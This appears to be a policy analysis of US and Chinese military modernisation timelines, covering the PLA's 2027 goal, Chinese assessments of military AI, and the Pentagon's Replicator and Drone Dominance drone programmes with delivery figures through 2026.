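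### A modernisation goal read as an invasion date

CSIS's 2021 commentary describes how China's 2027 goal was misread. Some American defence officials reportedly took it to mean "an eight year acceleration from 2035", as if China now planned to finish its military modernisation in 2027. Some news reports went further and said that China wanted to match the US military by then, more than two decades early. CSIS argues that the party had kept the old timetable and added a nearer goal to keep the PLA on it.

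The second mistake was to read a capability as a plan. In its 2021 report on China's military, the Pentagon wrote that meeting the 2027 goal would give China "more credible military options" over Taiwan, though in two other places it wrote only that this "could" happen. It also noted that Chinese media had linked the goal to an ability to force Taiwan to negotiate. News outlets in Taiwan and elsewhere then ran headlines saying that China "plans to force Taiwan to [the] negotiating table by 2027". The Pentagon had not said that China planned this, and had given no date for military action.

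CSIS thought that treating 2027 as an invasion date could lead the United States to buy the wrong forces. A government that expects war within a few years should move forces into the region and keep old ships and aircraft in service, even if research suffers, whereas one that expects war in the 2030s has time to invest in new technology. Treating 2027 as the date could also create false confidence that Taiwan was safe until then, although a move towards formal independence might provoke an attack at any time. Five years later, Liu (2026) similarly complained in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* that talk of 2027 distorts priorities and causes unnecessary panic.

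Most Chinese sources fit CSIS's interpretation. The Jamestown Foundation, another Washington research organisation, found that Chinese writers rarely link the 2027 goal explicitly to Taiwan, and that those who discuss a timetable for the island often have much later dates in mind. Chinese writers pay more attention to corruption and political loyalty than Western analysts do.

The main exception is a 2023 article by Lieutenant General He Lei, vice president of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. He wrote that the PLA had to meet the 2027 goal on time to be able to carry out its missions, which included unification with Taiwan, but he did not call 2027 a deadline for using force. The article is good evidence that at least one senior officer connected the goal with Taiwan by 2023. It is weaker evidence of what the party meant in 2020, because Americans had been publicly making the same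 connection for two years before the article appeared.

### The reported order to be ready by 2027

American officials can reply that their concern does not depend on the published goal. In February 2023 William Burns, then CIA director, said the agency knew from intelligence that Xi had told the PLA "to be ready by 2027 to conduct a successful invasion". He added that this did not mean Xi had decided to attack in 2027 or any other year (Wu, 2026, *2027「戴維森窗口」將至 戴維森：「希望我是錯的」*).

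The order is separate evidence, but outsiders cannot check it, because China has never publicly confirmed it and the CIA did not release the intelligence behind Burns's statement. If the order is real, the view that 2027 has nothing to do with Taiwan is wrong, but CSIS's view could still be right. CSIS had already accepted that China was probably seeking the ability to invade by 2027, and denied only that this amounted to a decision to invade.

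In late 2025 the Pentagon still believed that China was preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027, according to Army Times' *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). In March 2026 the US intelligence agencies said in their annual threat assessment that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027 and had no "fixed timeline for achieving unification". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Intelligence*, notes that this contradicts a common reading of Burns's statement. The assessment is consistent with what Burns actually said, since a leader can order an army to be ready for a war that he has not decided to fight.

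By October, American officials considered an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, partly because the PLA had fallen behind and partly because China wanted to see the result of Taiwan's 2028 election (The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026)). They also said that Xi had not withdrawn the readiness goal. One anonymous official expected more danger in 2028 if Taiwan's ruling party, which China regards as separatist, won again.

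Several former officials thought the March assessment too mild. The Washington Times (2026) quoted James Fanell, a former intelligence chief of the US Pacific Fleet, who called it "blatantly wrong". Fanell said that Xi and his predecessor Hu Jintao had both ordered the PLA to be able to take Taiwan by 2020. If he is right, China has already let one readiness date pass without invading, which is a reason not to read the next one as a timetable. Randy Schriver, a former Pentagon official, made the more serious objection that Xi could change his mind at any time and few people around him would dare to object. An assessment of current plans offers little protection against such a change.

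The same article shows how a claim can become more definite over five years. It reports that Davidson "disclosed" in 2021 that the PLA had been ordered to prepare to take Taiwan by 2027, but in the testimony Altman quotes, Davidson gave his own opinion about a threat and mentioned no order. The article also reports Burns as saying in 2023 that an assault was a matter of when, not if, but omits his warning that Xi had not decided to attack.

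### Chinese experts on the PLA's AI problems

Bresnick looked for evidence on whether the PLA will meet its AI goals, which is a separate question from whether it will invade. He read 130 articles on military AI published in Chinese-language journals from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers and researchers wrote 20 of those 59, and staff of Chinese defence companies and research organisations wrote 16.

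Their most basic complaint was about data. AI systems that learn from examples need many accurate ones, but experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA still kept some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. China has not fought a war since 1979, so it has little combat data. It can train systems on data from exercises, but they might behave differently in real fighting, which is larger and more intense. Even combat data might include mislabelled targets, because battles are confused and enemies use deception.

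The writers also worried about the equipment around the AI. An industry official wrote that Chinese sensors were well below the best foreign ones. Others doubted that military radio links could carry enough data, especially drone video, and complained about weak technical standards and testing. The writers suggested ways to deal with some of these problems, such as training AI on small samples, simulating more data and hiring commercial companies to process it.

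Many did not trust the AI itself, fearing that it could fail in unfamiliar conditions, misidentify civilians or friendly forces, or contribute to a war that neither side wanted. Most still favoured developing it. They also thought that the United States was ahead, and several cited publicly reported American tests as evidence. American defence officials feared that China would overtake them. Either at least one side was too pessimistic about its own relative position, or they were judging different things.

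Bresnick cautions that the articles' authors may not have known about secret programmes and that censorship may have removed the harshest criticism. He also counted recommendations as evidence of weakness, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career. This probably exaggerates the problems, since an engineer in any country might recommend better sensors. The articles are also dated. All of them appeared before DeepSeek released its reasoning model, and most appeared before the American export controls of October 2022 made advanced chips harder to obtain.

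There is less public evidence about progress, and much of it concerns purchases and training. Earlier CSET research found that the PLA was buying AI for intelligence analysis, logistics, navigation and target recognition. ISW's *China Taiwan Update July 31 2026* (2026), citing The Economist, reports that anonymous sources familiar with European intelligence said Chinese soldiers had trained in unmanned warfare at a Russian military complex near Volgograd. FDD's *China's Rapid Military Build-Up Highlighted in New Report* (2025) records that the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China also noted the PLA's increasing reliance on AI, but none of this evidence shows how well the systems work.

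### Procurement and purges

Even good civilian technology may be slow to reach Chinese soldiers. Xi made cooperation between civilian companies and the military a priority in 2017, but Tang describes slow progress. In 2019 the PLA's newspaper warned that the effort had slowed or stalled in some regions, although civilian companies in theory had full access to military programmes. In 2025 officials were still revising the procedures for certifying suppliers. The new plan's promise of "green channels" suggests that the normal ones still do not work well enough.

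Xi's anti-corruption campaign has also removed much of the military leadership. The Central Military Commission had seven members, but by October 2026 only two were active, including Xi. In July the leadership removed six more senior officers, some of them apparently linked to Zhang Youxia, a former vice chairman of the commission (Asia Society's *PLA Watch 25*). American officials told Reuters that the campaign had probably kept the PLA from doing all it intended in 2025. China's exercises that year were smaller and less threatening than in the previous few years, though they recovered somewhat in 2026.

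Tang thinks the purges could eventually have the opposite effect, because officers who have seen their superiors fall will be less inclined to ignore Xi's orders. He adds that the PLA made substantial progress in the past decade despite its inefficiency, so even a modest improvement could surprise foreigners. He advises military planners to always assume a capable adversary. That is prudent for one side alone, but Richardson's model suggests that if both sides did it, both would end up with more weapons.

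### When American estimates were too low

American forecasters have underestimated China before. In July 2009 Robert Gates, then defence secretary, said that China was projected to have no fifth-generation fighters, the most advanced stealthy type, by 2020. China's J-20, a fighter of this type, first flew in January 2011, while Gates was visiting Beijing, and entered service in 2017.

Nuclear warheads are a better test because the Pentagon has published repeated estimates of China's stockpile. In 2020 it put the stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to at least double over the next decade. Two years later it reported that the stockpile had passed 400. The forecast was not strictly wrong, because the Pentagon had written "at least", but a reader who planned for about 400 warheads in 2030 would have been off by eight years.

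In 2021, the Pentagon sharply raised its forecast of China's nuclear stockpile, to as many as 700 warheads by 2027 and at least 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China now has about 600, with more in production. The stockpile would have to grow by about a sixth within a year or so to reach 700 in 2027, so the 2021 forecast for that year may turn out slightly too high.

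Spending is another reason not to be complacent. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* describes a Washington consultancy's finding that China now spends more on military equipment each year than the United States. Such comparisons depend heavily on how analysts convert Chinese prices into dollars, and total equipment spending doesn't show how much of the equipment uses AI.

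These cases are a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that the PLA will fail, but not a reason to raise every estimate of its AI. China, like the Soviet Union during the missile gap, published no figures that could have corrected the forecasts, though this time the forecasts were too low. AI estimates also largely lack the kind of evidence that improved the warhead estimates. In 2021 researchers found hundreds of new missile silos in commercial satellite pictures of China's western deserts. Such pictures would not show software that helps a commander choose targets, and a drone that can find its own target may look the same from above as one that needs a pilot.

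## Replicator: thousands of American drones by August 2025, as seen from China

On 28 August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the American deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, a programme to supply US forces with cheap autonomous drones. Her goal was "multiple thousands, in multiple domains, within the next 18-24 months", according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. The domains could include air, land, sea and space. Unlike any of China's military goals, the target had both a rough quantity and a deadline, August 2025.

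Hicks also named the rival, which governments seldom do when they publish such targets. "We'll counter the PLA's mass with mass of our own," she said, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The following month she said that China's leaders should consider the risks of aggression every day and conclude that "today is not the day", as quoted in *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, a study of the programme by Harvard's Belfer Center.

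### Announcing the number before choosing the drones

Hicks and her speechwriter, Aaron Sherman, later wrote an insiders' history of Replicator, *Move Fast and Scale* (2026). It traces the idea to June 2023, when an adviser suggested pushing one large project through the Pentagon quickly to show that it could be done. For several weeks they called it "The Thing". Hicks chose uncrewed systems partly because the armed services had resisted them for years. The navy, for instance, had turned its planned carrier-based surveillance and strike drone into a tanker that refuels other aircraft.

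The phrase "multiple thousands" came from a small team's check of whether programmes already in the budget could supply enough drones within two years. The team drafted the press release early on and asked intelligence specialists how to word it for Chinese readers. The Pentagon chose the drones only after the speech.

Hicks kept the plan from most of the Pentagon until the evening before she announced it, because she expected officials to weaken it. Once the plan was public, they could not easily back out. This resembles what Fearon called tying hands, although Hicks mainly wanted to commit her own colleagues. She left office in January 2025, seven months before the deadline, so she did not have to answer for the result as an official.

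### One billion dollars and a secret quantity

The week after the announcement, Hicks said that Replicator would need no new funding because the Pentagon could expand existing programmes, according to Defense Daily's *Replicator Initiative To Field Thousands Of Drones Won’t Need New Funding*. In March 2024 she put the cost at about $1 billion over two years. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) breaks the same total into $300 million that the Pentagon asked to move from other programmes, $200 million that Congress provided for fiscal 2024, and $500 million that the Pentagon requested for fiscal 2025. Congress failed to pass a regular defence budget for 2025. A separate law in July 2025 included $500 million that appears to match the request, but the August deadline was only weeks away.

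Hicks and Sherman also describe the cost as "about 0.5 percent" of the defence budget, but even the full $1 billion was little more than 0.1 per cent of one year's budget of over $800 billion. A foreign analyst who worked from the percentage would have expected a programme of about $4 billion.

The Pentagon approved the first systems in December 2023 and began naming them the following May. They included the Switchblade 600, which circles over an area and then flies into its target. A second group, which Hicks approved in summer 2024, included two small aircraft, Anduril's Ghost-X and the C-100 from Performance Drone Works. The Pentagon also confirmed that it had chosen uncrewed boats and another small aircraft, Anduril's Altius-600. It picked seven companies to write software to help the machines operate together.

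Both adjectives in the target, "attritable" and "autonomous", were open to dispute. VOA reported that the Pentagon defined attritable systems as uncrewed, affordable and reusable, but a Switchblade destroys itself when it attacks. At the first planning meeting, one of the armed services asked for a clear definition that would not conflict with its other projects. The Belfer Center's study estimated that fully autonomous weapons for defending Taiwan, which could complete a mission without human control, were at least five years away. The drones due by August 2025 could therefore be only partly autonomous.

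The exact quantity was secret. Some executives at companies with Replicator contracts told The Washington Times that even they did not know it. Members of Congress complained that they could not get information, though Hicks replied in August 2024 that the Pentagon had briefed them nearly 40 times since the previous October, Breaking Defense reported. Hicks and Sherman write that the Pentagon and Congress also agreed to acknowledge a smaller sum for 2024 than the real one.

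Pentagon officials explain that they wanted China to know Replicator's intention and deadline but not the details, which China could have used to prepare or to steal the designs. This was a coherent plan for deterrence. But an analyst in Beijing could not tell from the public information whether the target was 2,000 drones or 9,000, and nobody without access to classified information could check whether the Pentagon had met the target.

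### Hundreds by the deadline

While still in office, Hicks said that Replicator was "on track" to reach its goal by the end of August 2025, according to the Department of Defense. But that summer T.S. Allen, who directed the first part of the programme, said at a Brookings Institution event that his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" and had "thousands more on contract". DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* reported these remarks and asked the Pentagon for an update. A defence official replied that the administration was working towards the "successful transition" of Replicator's drones to the forces that would use them, but gave no figures.

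The Congressional Research Service also wrote that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of drones by the summer of 2025. Its source was one former official, and it linked to a Brookings event on Replicator, so it was probably repeating Allen's estimate. The Washington Times interviewed a dozen people and concluded that the programme "seems to have fielded only hundreds", but it also cited the Congressional Research Service. The public evidence for the shortfall therefore depends more on one man's estimate than the number of reports suggests.

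Allen was in a good position to know, however, and the delivery rate needed makes it unlikely that the Pentagon caught up in time. He left in June, about two months before the deadline. Suppose "hundreds" meant 900 and "multiple thousands" meant only 2,000. Manufacturers would have delivered 900 drones in the roughly 13 months after the first deliveries in May 2024, and would have had to deliver another 1,100 in two months, about eight times the earlier rate. Hicks and Sherman say they do not know whether the Pentagon met the target on time, and suggest that it may have done so since.

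The people involved disagree about the causes. Some told The Washington Times that the Pentagon's purchasing rules made delivery within two years of a contract almost impossible, as the military analyst Bill Greenwalt had warned Congress in October 2023. Others blamed the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that coordinated Replicator, for favouring new companies whose products were still prototypes. Wildfires in California may have slowed some factories. One former official said that the Trump administration treated Replicator as a Biden project of very low priority. Another said that the unit had to buy drones itself because the armed services were buying fewer. Several of these explanations could be true at once, and Congress made the work harder by passing the 2024 budget six months late.

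Even if the drones arrived on time, they might not have suited a war in the Pacific. The Congressional Research Service asked whether they could fly far enough and cope with the weather there. Replicator's planned quantity was also modest by the standards of the war in Ukraine, which had inspired the program. The service cites an estimate that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month.

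In November 2025 the Pentagon told The Washington Times that it had moved Replicator to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new office within Special Operations Command. The Pentagon later requested $54.6 billion for the group. A separate task force took over Replicator's second part, which buys defences against drones.

### The case that procurement was the larger aim

Replicator's defenders argue that the drones were partly meant to change how the Pentagon buys weapons. Hicks made this argument well before the deadline, saying in her 2023 speech that the programme was about "driving culture change just as much as technology change", according to the Department of Defense. Sherman liked the name because it suggested that the Pentagon could repeat the process with other weapons.

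Some evidence suggests that the process did become faster. The Pentagon normally takes one to two years to confirm what commanders need and choose systems to meet it. For Replicator it did both in under four months, partly by putting officials on a secure call together instead of passing a memo from office to office. Of the more than 30 companies that had won contracts by November 2024, three-quarters were not traditional defence contractors.

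Replicator's effect on the rest of the Pentagon is harder to show. Hicks and Sherman estimate that the law of July 2025 put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of system that Replicator had bought, but they do not expect anyone to confirm the figure. Doug Beck, who had led the Defense Innovation Unit, praised Hegseth's later reforms as the next level of the same transformation. The Pentagon denied that Replicator had been a template and called it "one of many case studies" of how officials used to go around the system. Former officials want credit for the reforms, and Hegseth's Pentagon has little reason to share it with them. The war in Ukraine would also have pushed any administration towards buying more drones.

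The wider aim had no number or date, so no one can show that the Pentagon missed it. But if Replicator's defenders are right, China has more to worry about than the drones that were delivered. A few hundred small drones would not last long in a war, but the Pentagon could keep replacing them if it had learned to buy them quickly.

### Mockery and serious study in China

Three days after Hicks's first speech, Chinese state television broadcast a segment called "Pentagon Launches 'Replicator' Plan Against China", with a hologram of Hicks beside the presenter. About a year later it ran a half-hour programme on the Replicator "conspiracy" and showed text from the speech. Hicks and Sherman concluded that their words had "touched a nerve". They may be right, but Chinese television also has reason to cover an American plan aimed at China regardless of what military leaders think of it.

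Much of the Chinese reaction concerned Hellscape, a related American plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with so many drones that a Chinese invasion force could hardly operate there. The US command in the Pacific first used the term in August 2023, the same month as Hicks's announcement, and Admiral Paparo later promoted it. Replicator was supposed to help provide the large numbers of cheap drones that Hellscape would need.

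*Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a study for the US Naval War College, is the best public evidence of how Chinese readers understood the two plans. It found that official sources responded with threats and ridicule. A defence ministry spokesman said that Americans who advocated Hellscape "should prepare to burn in hell" and called them "extremely psychotic". China's leading military news outlet called the United States a "paper tiger" and suggested that all of Taiwan's defenders would be dead before American help arrived.

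Many Chinese military experts were more respectful. They accepted the basic idea of using large numbers of cheap drones and saw it as a key to future war. Christopher Sharman, who directs the institute that published Easton's study, noted that senior officials and prominent commentators did most of the mocking, while people in the defence industry seemed considerably less dismissive.

These reactions are compatible, because an engineer can respect an idea and still doubt that the Pentagon will carry it out on time. Hicks and Sherman quote Chinese commentators who called Replicator "impossible to achieve" and "a fantasy". As a forecast for August 2025, this was closer to the truth than Hicks's assurance that the programme was on track. Easton concludes that Communist Party authorities find the ideas unsettling but are probably not convinced that the American efforts have succeeded.

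Some Chinese observers also suspected that Replicator was a ploy to weaken China's resolve over Taiwan and force it into costly reactions. They were largely right about the aims, which American officials had made public. Hicks had said that she wanted to influence China's leaders, and the Congressional Research Service lists an unfavourable "cost-exchange ratio" for the adversary among Replicator's purposes. For example, if China used a $500,000 missile to shoot down a $50,000 drone, it would spend ten dollars for every dollar the United States lost.

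The experts' proposals would avoid much of that expense. Easton reports that they recommended laser weapons for ships, better intelligence and electronic warfare, and attacks on American supply lines. A laser costs a lot to develop, but each shot uses little more than electricity, and a jammer can affect many drones at once. Neither requires China to match the American drones in number. These were experts' proposals, however, not government spending decisions.

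### Chinese drone plans before 2023

Judging whether Replicator caused any of China's drone programmes requires knowing what China was already doing. Ditter (2025), in *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare*, reviewed Chinese military and technical writing from 2019 to 2024 for the American research organisation CNA. The paper is mainly about swarms, groups of drones that coordinate with one another. China took most of the important steps before Hicks's speech.

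| Date | Development |
|---|---|
| 1960s | China begins developing target and reconnaissance drones |
| 2018 | AVIC, the state aircraft maker, aims for a "high-end breakthrough" in drones by 2025 and world-class technology by 2035 |
| 2020 | Researchers report a test of a vehicle that can launch a swarm of 48 drones |
| March 2021 | A new five-year plan calls for "intelligentized" weapons |
| May 2021 | State television reports a test of a launcher for up to 200 drones |
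| July 2021 | An amphibious brigade practises seizing an island with a swarm leading the attack |
| **August 2023** | **Hicks announces Replicator** |
| February 2024 | Chinese naval researchers publish a model of how far away a ship's laser could destroy a drone |
| June 2024 | A Chinese team publishes simulations of a blockade of an island, roughly the shape of Taiwan, by uncrewed systems alone |

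Even the two items after the speech are weak evidence of a response to Replicator. The researchers may have begun the laser work before August 2023. Chinese institutes also had other reasons to study it, because they were following work on anti-drone weapons in several countries and the war in Ukraine had shown what small drones could do. Ditter's account of the causes does not mention Replicator.

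Chinese specialists were reacting to American work on drones before Replicator existed. In 2021 an article in the journal of China's National University of Defense Technology called for faster research on swarms because of the "realistic threat" from American progress. Chinese authors also used American research to look for weaknesses. One article cited simulations from the US Naval Postgraduate School in which eight drones attacked a destroyer and an average of 2.8 got through its defences. The Pentagon launched Replicator partly in reaction to China's larger numbers of ships and missiles.

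Their other motives were at least as strong. Ditter's central finding is that the PLA is developing swarms to help with an invasion of Taiwan. It would need to plan for that regardless of what the Pentagon announced. China has also studied the war in Ukraine more systematically than any other outside power, according to The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war’s latest drone tactics?* (2026). Ditter describes Chinese articles that drew detailed lessons from the war, including the need for regular drone drills and better protection against jamming.

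A Chinese financial report forecast that demand for military drones would grow by two-thirds, from about 6 billion yuan in 2023 to more than 10 billion by 2025. But the forecast assumed that China devoted about the same share of its defence budget to drones as the United States, 0.4 per cent, so it cannot show that Chinese spending rose in response to an American programme.

China might not respond by matching American numbers. In the blockade simulations, once a drone force was large and varied enough, adding more or better drones "did not necessarily yield better results". A planner who accepted this would look for a mix of drones that could do the job and give less weight to the size of the American target.

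### Deterrence and the security dilemma

The Belfer Center's study, written before the deadline, predicted that Replicator "will fuel the U.S.-China security dilemma". China would probably respond by building more drones and defences of its own, and the study warned that China might win such a race because it has more factories and lower costs. Chinese companies hold 90 per cent of the world market for consumer drones, according to an industry association that Ditter cites.

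Yet the same study supported the programme and called for sustained leadership. It noted that in war games over Taiwan the United States could lose dozens of ships and run out of long-range munitions within the first week. On this view, American restraint would leave a gap that China could exploit, and cheap drones could help fill it. Dispersed drones would also give Chinese commanders more targets to find and make them less confident of a quick victory. This reasoning follows the deterrence model rather than the spiral model, though according to the study the United States could reduce the danger of escalation by introducing the weapons responsibly.

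Even a successful Replicator would have deterred some Chinese actions better than others. According to the study, a blockade was China's most likely strategy against Taiwan, and American leaders would be reluctant to use fully autonomous weapons against it for fear of escalation. They would probably limit the machines to tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying smart mines.

Easton's findings fit the security dilemma somewhat better than successful deterrence. Chinese leaders would be deterred only if they believed that the drones would exist in large numbers and work, and that belief seems to have been weak. Experts need to believe only that the drones might do so to recommend countermeasures, and enough of them did to produce a list of proposals. Deterrence could still have worked in ways that nobody can observe, since leaders seldom announce that a rival has made them more cautious.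 The prediction of an arms race is also unproven, because no public evidence shows that Replicator itself raised Chinese spending.

If China adopts the countermeasures, they could affect the kind of drone the United States builds next. The U.S. Army War College's *Rethinking Denial* judges that Chinese lasers, microwave weapons and jammers pose a significant challenge to Hellscape, although the PLA's current systems have notable limitations. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator. The Belfer Center's study expected better defences of this kind to make fully autonomous weapons more urgent, because they can operate without the link. Chinese purchases of jammers could therefore lead to more autonomy in American drones, even if China never bought an extra drone itself.

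Replicator's public shortfall in 2025 could have reassured China for a time, because anyone who followed the American press could read Allen's remarks and notice the official silence. But in July 2025, before Replicator's deadline, Hegseth issued a memo on "Drone Dominance", and the Pentagon later set a target of 300,000 drones. Chinese analysts could judge the new target against the hundreds of drones that Replicator had delivered.

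## The Pentagon's targets of 2025 and 2026: 300,000 drones and three million AI users

Replicator's managers kept the number of drones secret. For Drone Dominance, the next large American drone programme, the Pentagon published the quantities, prices, manufacturers' names and a running count of deliveries, so anyone in Beijing or Moscow can compare the promise with the result. The Pentagon's other big target was to give AI tools to three million staff. Officials have released plenty of figures about that too, but these are much harder to interpret because officials have counted users in so many ways.

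### Four phases and several totals

In July 2025 Hegseth told the armed services to equip every squad with small one-way attack drones by the end of fiscal 2026 (30 September 2026), according to Breaking Defense's *Under ‘Drone Dominance’ push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026). That December the Pentagon published a plan for buying them. About every six months, companies compete in a "gauntlet", where service members fly the drones on mock missions and score them. The companies with the best scores then receive orders at a price the Pentagon announced in advance. The dates, quantities and prices in the table come from Washington Technology's *Pentagon launches $1B program to build industrial base for U.S. attack drones* (2025), and the last column multiplies quantity by price.

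| Phase | Planned dates | Drones | Price each | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February–July 2026 | 30,000 | $5,000 | $150 million |
| 2 | August 2026–January 2027 | 60,000 | $5,000 | $300 million |
| 3 | February–July 2027 | 100,000 | $3,000 | $300 million |
| 4 | August 2027–January 2028 | 150,000 | $2,300 | $345 million |
| **Total** | | **340,000** | | **$1,095 million** |

The cost is almost exactly the $1.1 billion that the programme's manager, Travis Metz, told senators he had to spend. The fiscal 2027 request under the same name is far larger, at $53.6 billion, but it also covers much else.

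The quantities add up to 340,000, and DSEI Gateway News, a defence trade publication, attributed "around 340,000" to the Pentagon. The headline of an official announcement gave a lower figure (U.S. Army, *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, 2025). *Pentagon seeking industry input ahead of launching $1B drone dominance program* (Maher, 2025) reported that the request to industry was for more than 200,000 by 2027, and the Drone Dominance Program's website used the same number. At a hearing on 5 March 2026, Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, said he expected "300,000 drones by next year" (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026).

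The date may explain much of the difference. Under the plan, companies would deliver a total of 190,000 drones by July 2027, pass 200,000 soon after the fourth phase began, and reach 340,000 only in January 2028. The plan allows for fewer than 90,000 by the start of 2027, so a reader who took "by 2027" to mean the start of that year would expect more drones than planned.

The total also depends on the price. If a drone still cost $5,000 in the last two phases, $1.1 billion would buy only 220,000. Metz told the senators that he hoped to get below $2,000. Three months later, the Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, gave the aim as about $3,000 in *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway*. If drones cost that much in both later phases and the budget didn't grow, the programme would end with about 307,000. A foreign analyst could reasonably treat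 200,000 as the Pentagon's cautious figure and 340,000 as its hope.

### 13,440 deliveries by late August

The first gauntlet took place at Fort Benning, Georgia, in February and March 2026. Metz told the senators that the winners would receive orders for 30,000 drones and deliver them over the next five months.

In June the programme's public tracker listed orders for only 20,000 drones, partly because Napatree, the company in third place, had no contract yet, Breaking Defense reported. That same month a Department of War article referred to "the purchase of 30,000 drones" and quoted Metz as saying that his team had ordered them. A rival who relied on that article would have overestimated the orders by 50%, but could have corrected the mistake by checking the programme's website.

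By 25 August the tracker listed 22,320 drones ordered and 13,440 delivered, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). Companies had therefore delivered 60 per cent of what the Pentagon had ordered, 45 per cent of the 30,000 it had planned for the phase, and 4.5 per cent of the target of 300,000. The 45 per cent figure is the best measure of whether the programme was on schedule, because the plan called for 30,000 drones by August 2026, not 300,000.

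The contracts required delivery of half the drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. More than five months after the competition, only three of the 11 companies had finished. Neros Technologies finished first, in early July, and received a bonus order for 2,000 more drones. Perennial Autonomy, which had replaced Napatree, had no deliveries on the tracker.

Drones counted as "delivered" include some that the military has not yet accepted. By June Neros had shipped 2,400 drones, but the military had accepted only 1,040. In August every drone from three other companies was still "pending inspection". Inside Unmanned Systems suggests that inspectors may have found problems with components, or that the delay may be bureaucratic.

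Even so, Replicator had delivered only hundreds of drones by its deadline, while Drone Dominance passed 13,000 in less than six months. The comparison is a little unfair because Drone Dominance's drones are smaller and cheaper than many of Replicator's, but the Pentagon had clearly become better at buying drones in quantity.

### The shortage of non-Chinese parts

Ukraine and Russia build millions of small drones a year, largely from cheap Chinese parts. American law bars the military from buying drones with certain critical components from China, so American manufacturers have to find substitutes. Inside Unmanned Systems gives a parts shortage across nearly the whole industry as the likely reason for the late deliveries. Companies had trouble getting sensors, motors, batteries, chips, speed controllers and navigation systems. Senator Jeanne Shaheen told the March hearing that only one American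 company made drone motors, a firm in her own state of New Hampshire. When another senator asked whether it could make them at scale, Metz said that it could not yet but would.

Owen West, the Pentagon's senior adviser for Drone Dominance, had told the senators that the order would "stress our domestic supply chain" and show where the government needed to lend money. The government later lent $800 million to Performance Drone Works, which had supplied Replicator, to mass-produce components. In its request for entries to the second phase, the Office of the Secretary of War (2026) said the programme was meant to result in several American companies able to make cheap drones in large numbers from secure supplies.

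If the aim was to build an industry, late deliveries helped to identify the parts that American factories could not yet supply. But this argument makes it hard to judge the programme a failure, since supporters could cite prompt deliveries as proof of success and late ones as proof that the industry needed the orders. The second phase is a better test because it requires twice as many drones and, according to Metz, will ban all Chinese motors and batteries. If companies meet that schedule, the delays of 2026 will seem useful.

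### The second phase and the pace required

The second gauntlet ended at Fort Carson, Colorado, in the late summer of 2026. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) reports that service members flew 1,858 sorties with 23 models. All 11 models tested at long distance flew 15 kilometres, whereas only 24 per cent of drones in the first gauntlet had managed 10. The improvement is probably real, but the second event had a separate "deep strike" category, so companies could enter drones designed for range.

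The Pentagon then planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners. Together with the first-phase orders, that would make roughly 82,000, or 27 per cent of the 300,000 target. No delivery count later than 25 August was found for either phase. Preparations for the third phase had already begun. *Drone Dominance*, a page by NSTXL, the consortium that handles the applications, lists the request for entries as closed.

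Deliveries sped up from a total of 2,960 drones when Breaking Defense checked in June to 13,440 by late August, or about 4,000 a month over that period. Companies would have to average nearly 12,000 a month to reach 200,000 by the end of 2027, and about 19,000 a month to reach 340,000 by January 2028. These rates are high for American industry but low by the standards of the war in Ukraine. Metz expected Ukraine to build about 500,000 drones a month in 2026, more than the American programme would buy in two years.

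The tracker does not show whether every squad had a drone by 30 September. Metz said in March that the first deliveries would go to roughly 17 units, so this programme alone is unlikely to have met Hegseth's deadline. The armed services were also buying drones separately.

A larger number appeared in November, when Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) reported deliveries by the Pentagon office for uncrewed systems to the American command in the Middle East. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) explains that more than 24,000 of these systems were defences against drones. Only about 1,300 were one-way attack drones, so adding all 25,000 to the Drone Dominance total would overstate it.

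Those 1,300 and the tracker's 13,440 total fewer than 15,000. In October Hegseth had spoken of "hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year". The two counts leave out some purchases by the armed services, and the tracker figure was already more than a month old, but these limitations seem unlikely to explain such a large gap.

### Drones mainly for training

China has less reason to fear these drones than the total suggests. Metz told the senators he expected American forces to use the "vast bulk" of them in training exercises within months of delivery. He thought proper training would use up hundreds of thousands a year. If so, the Pentagon could buy 340,000 drones by January 2028 but have far fewer in stock at any one time.

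Many of the drones would also be of little use in the Pacific. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked about the distances there, Metz answered that many of the models in the competition "don't apply for many of the missions". A drone with a range of 15 kilometres cannot cross the Taiwan Strait, which is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Troops already on Taiwan could still use such drones against a landing, and soldiers who train with cheap drones may learn to use better ones more quickly.

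It is also unclear how many of the drones use AI. The programme's website referred only to drones, but by June the Department of War was referring to more than 200,000 "artificial intelligence-enabled drones". Western writers had made the same change to Russia's 30 per cent target, but this time the change came from the government that set the target. Most drones in the first phase were first-person-view models steered by pilots. Metz said that some entrants had software that recognised a target over the last 100 metres, while others used a fibre-optic cable to protect the pilot's link from jamming. He told senators that human operators supervised the drones "100 percent of the time". West hoped to add more autonomy by the second or third competition.

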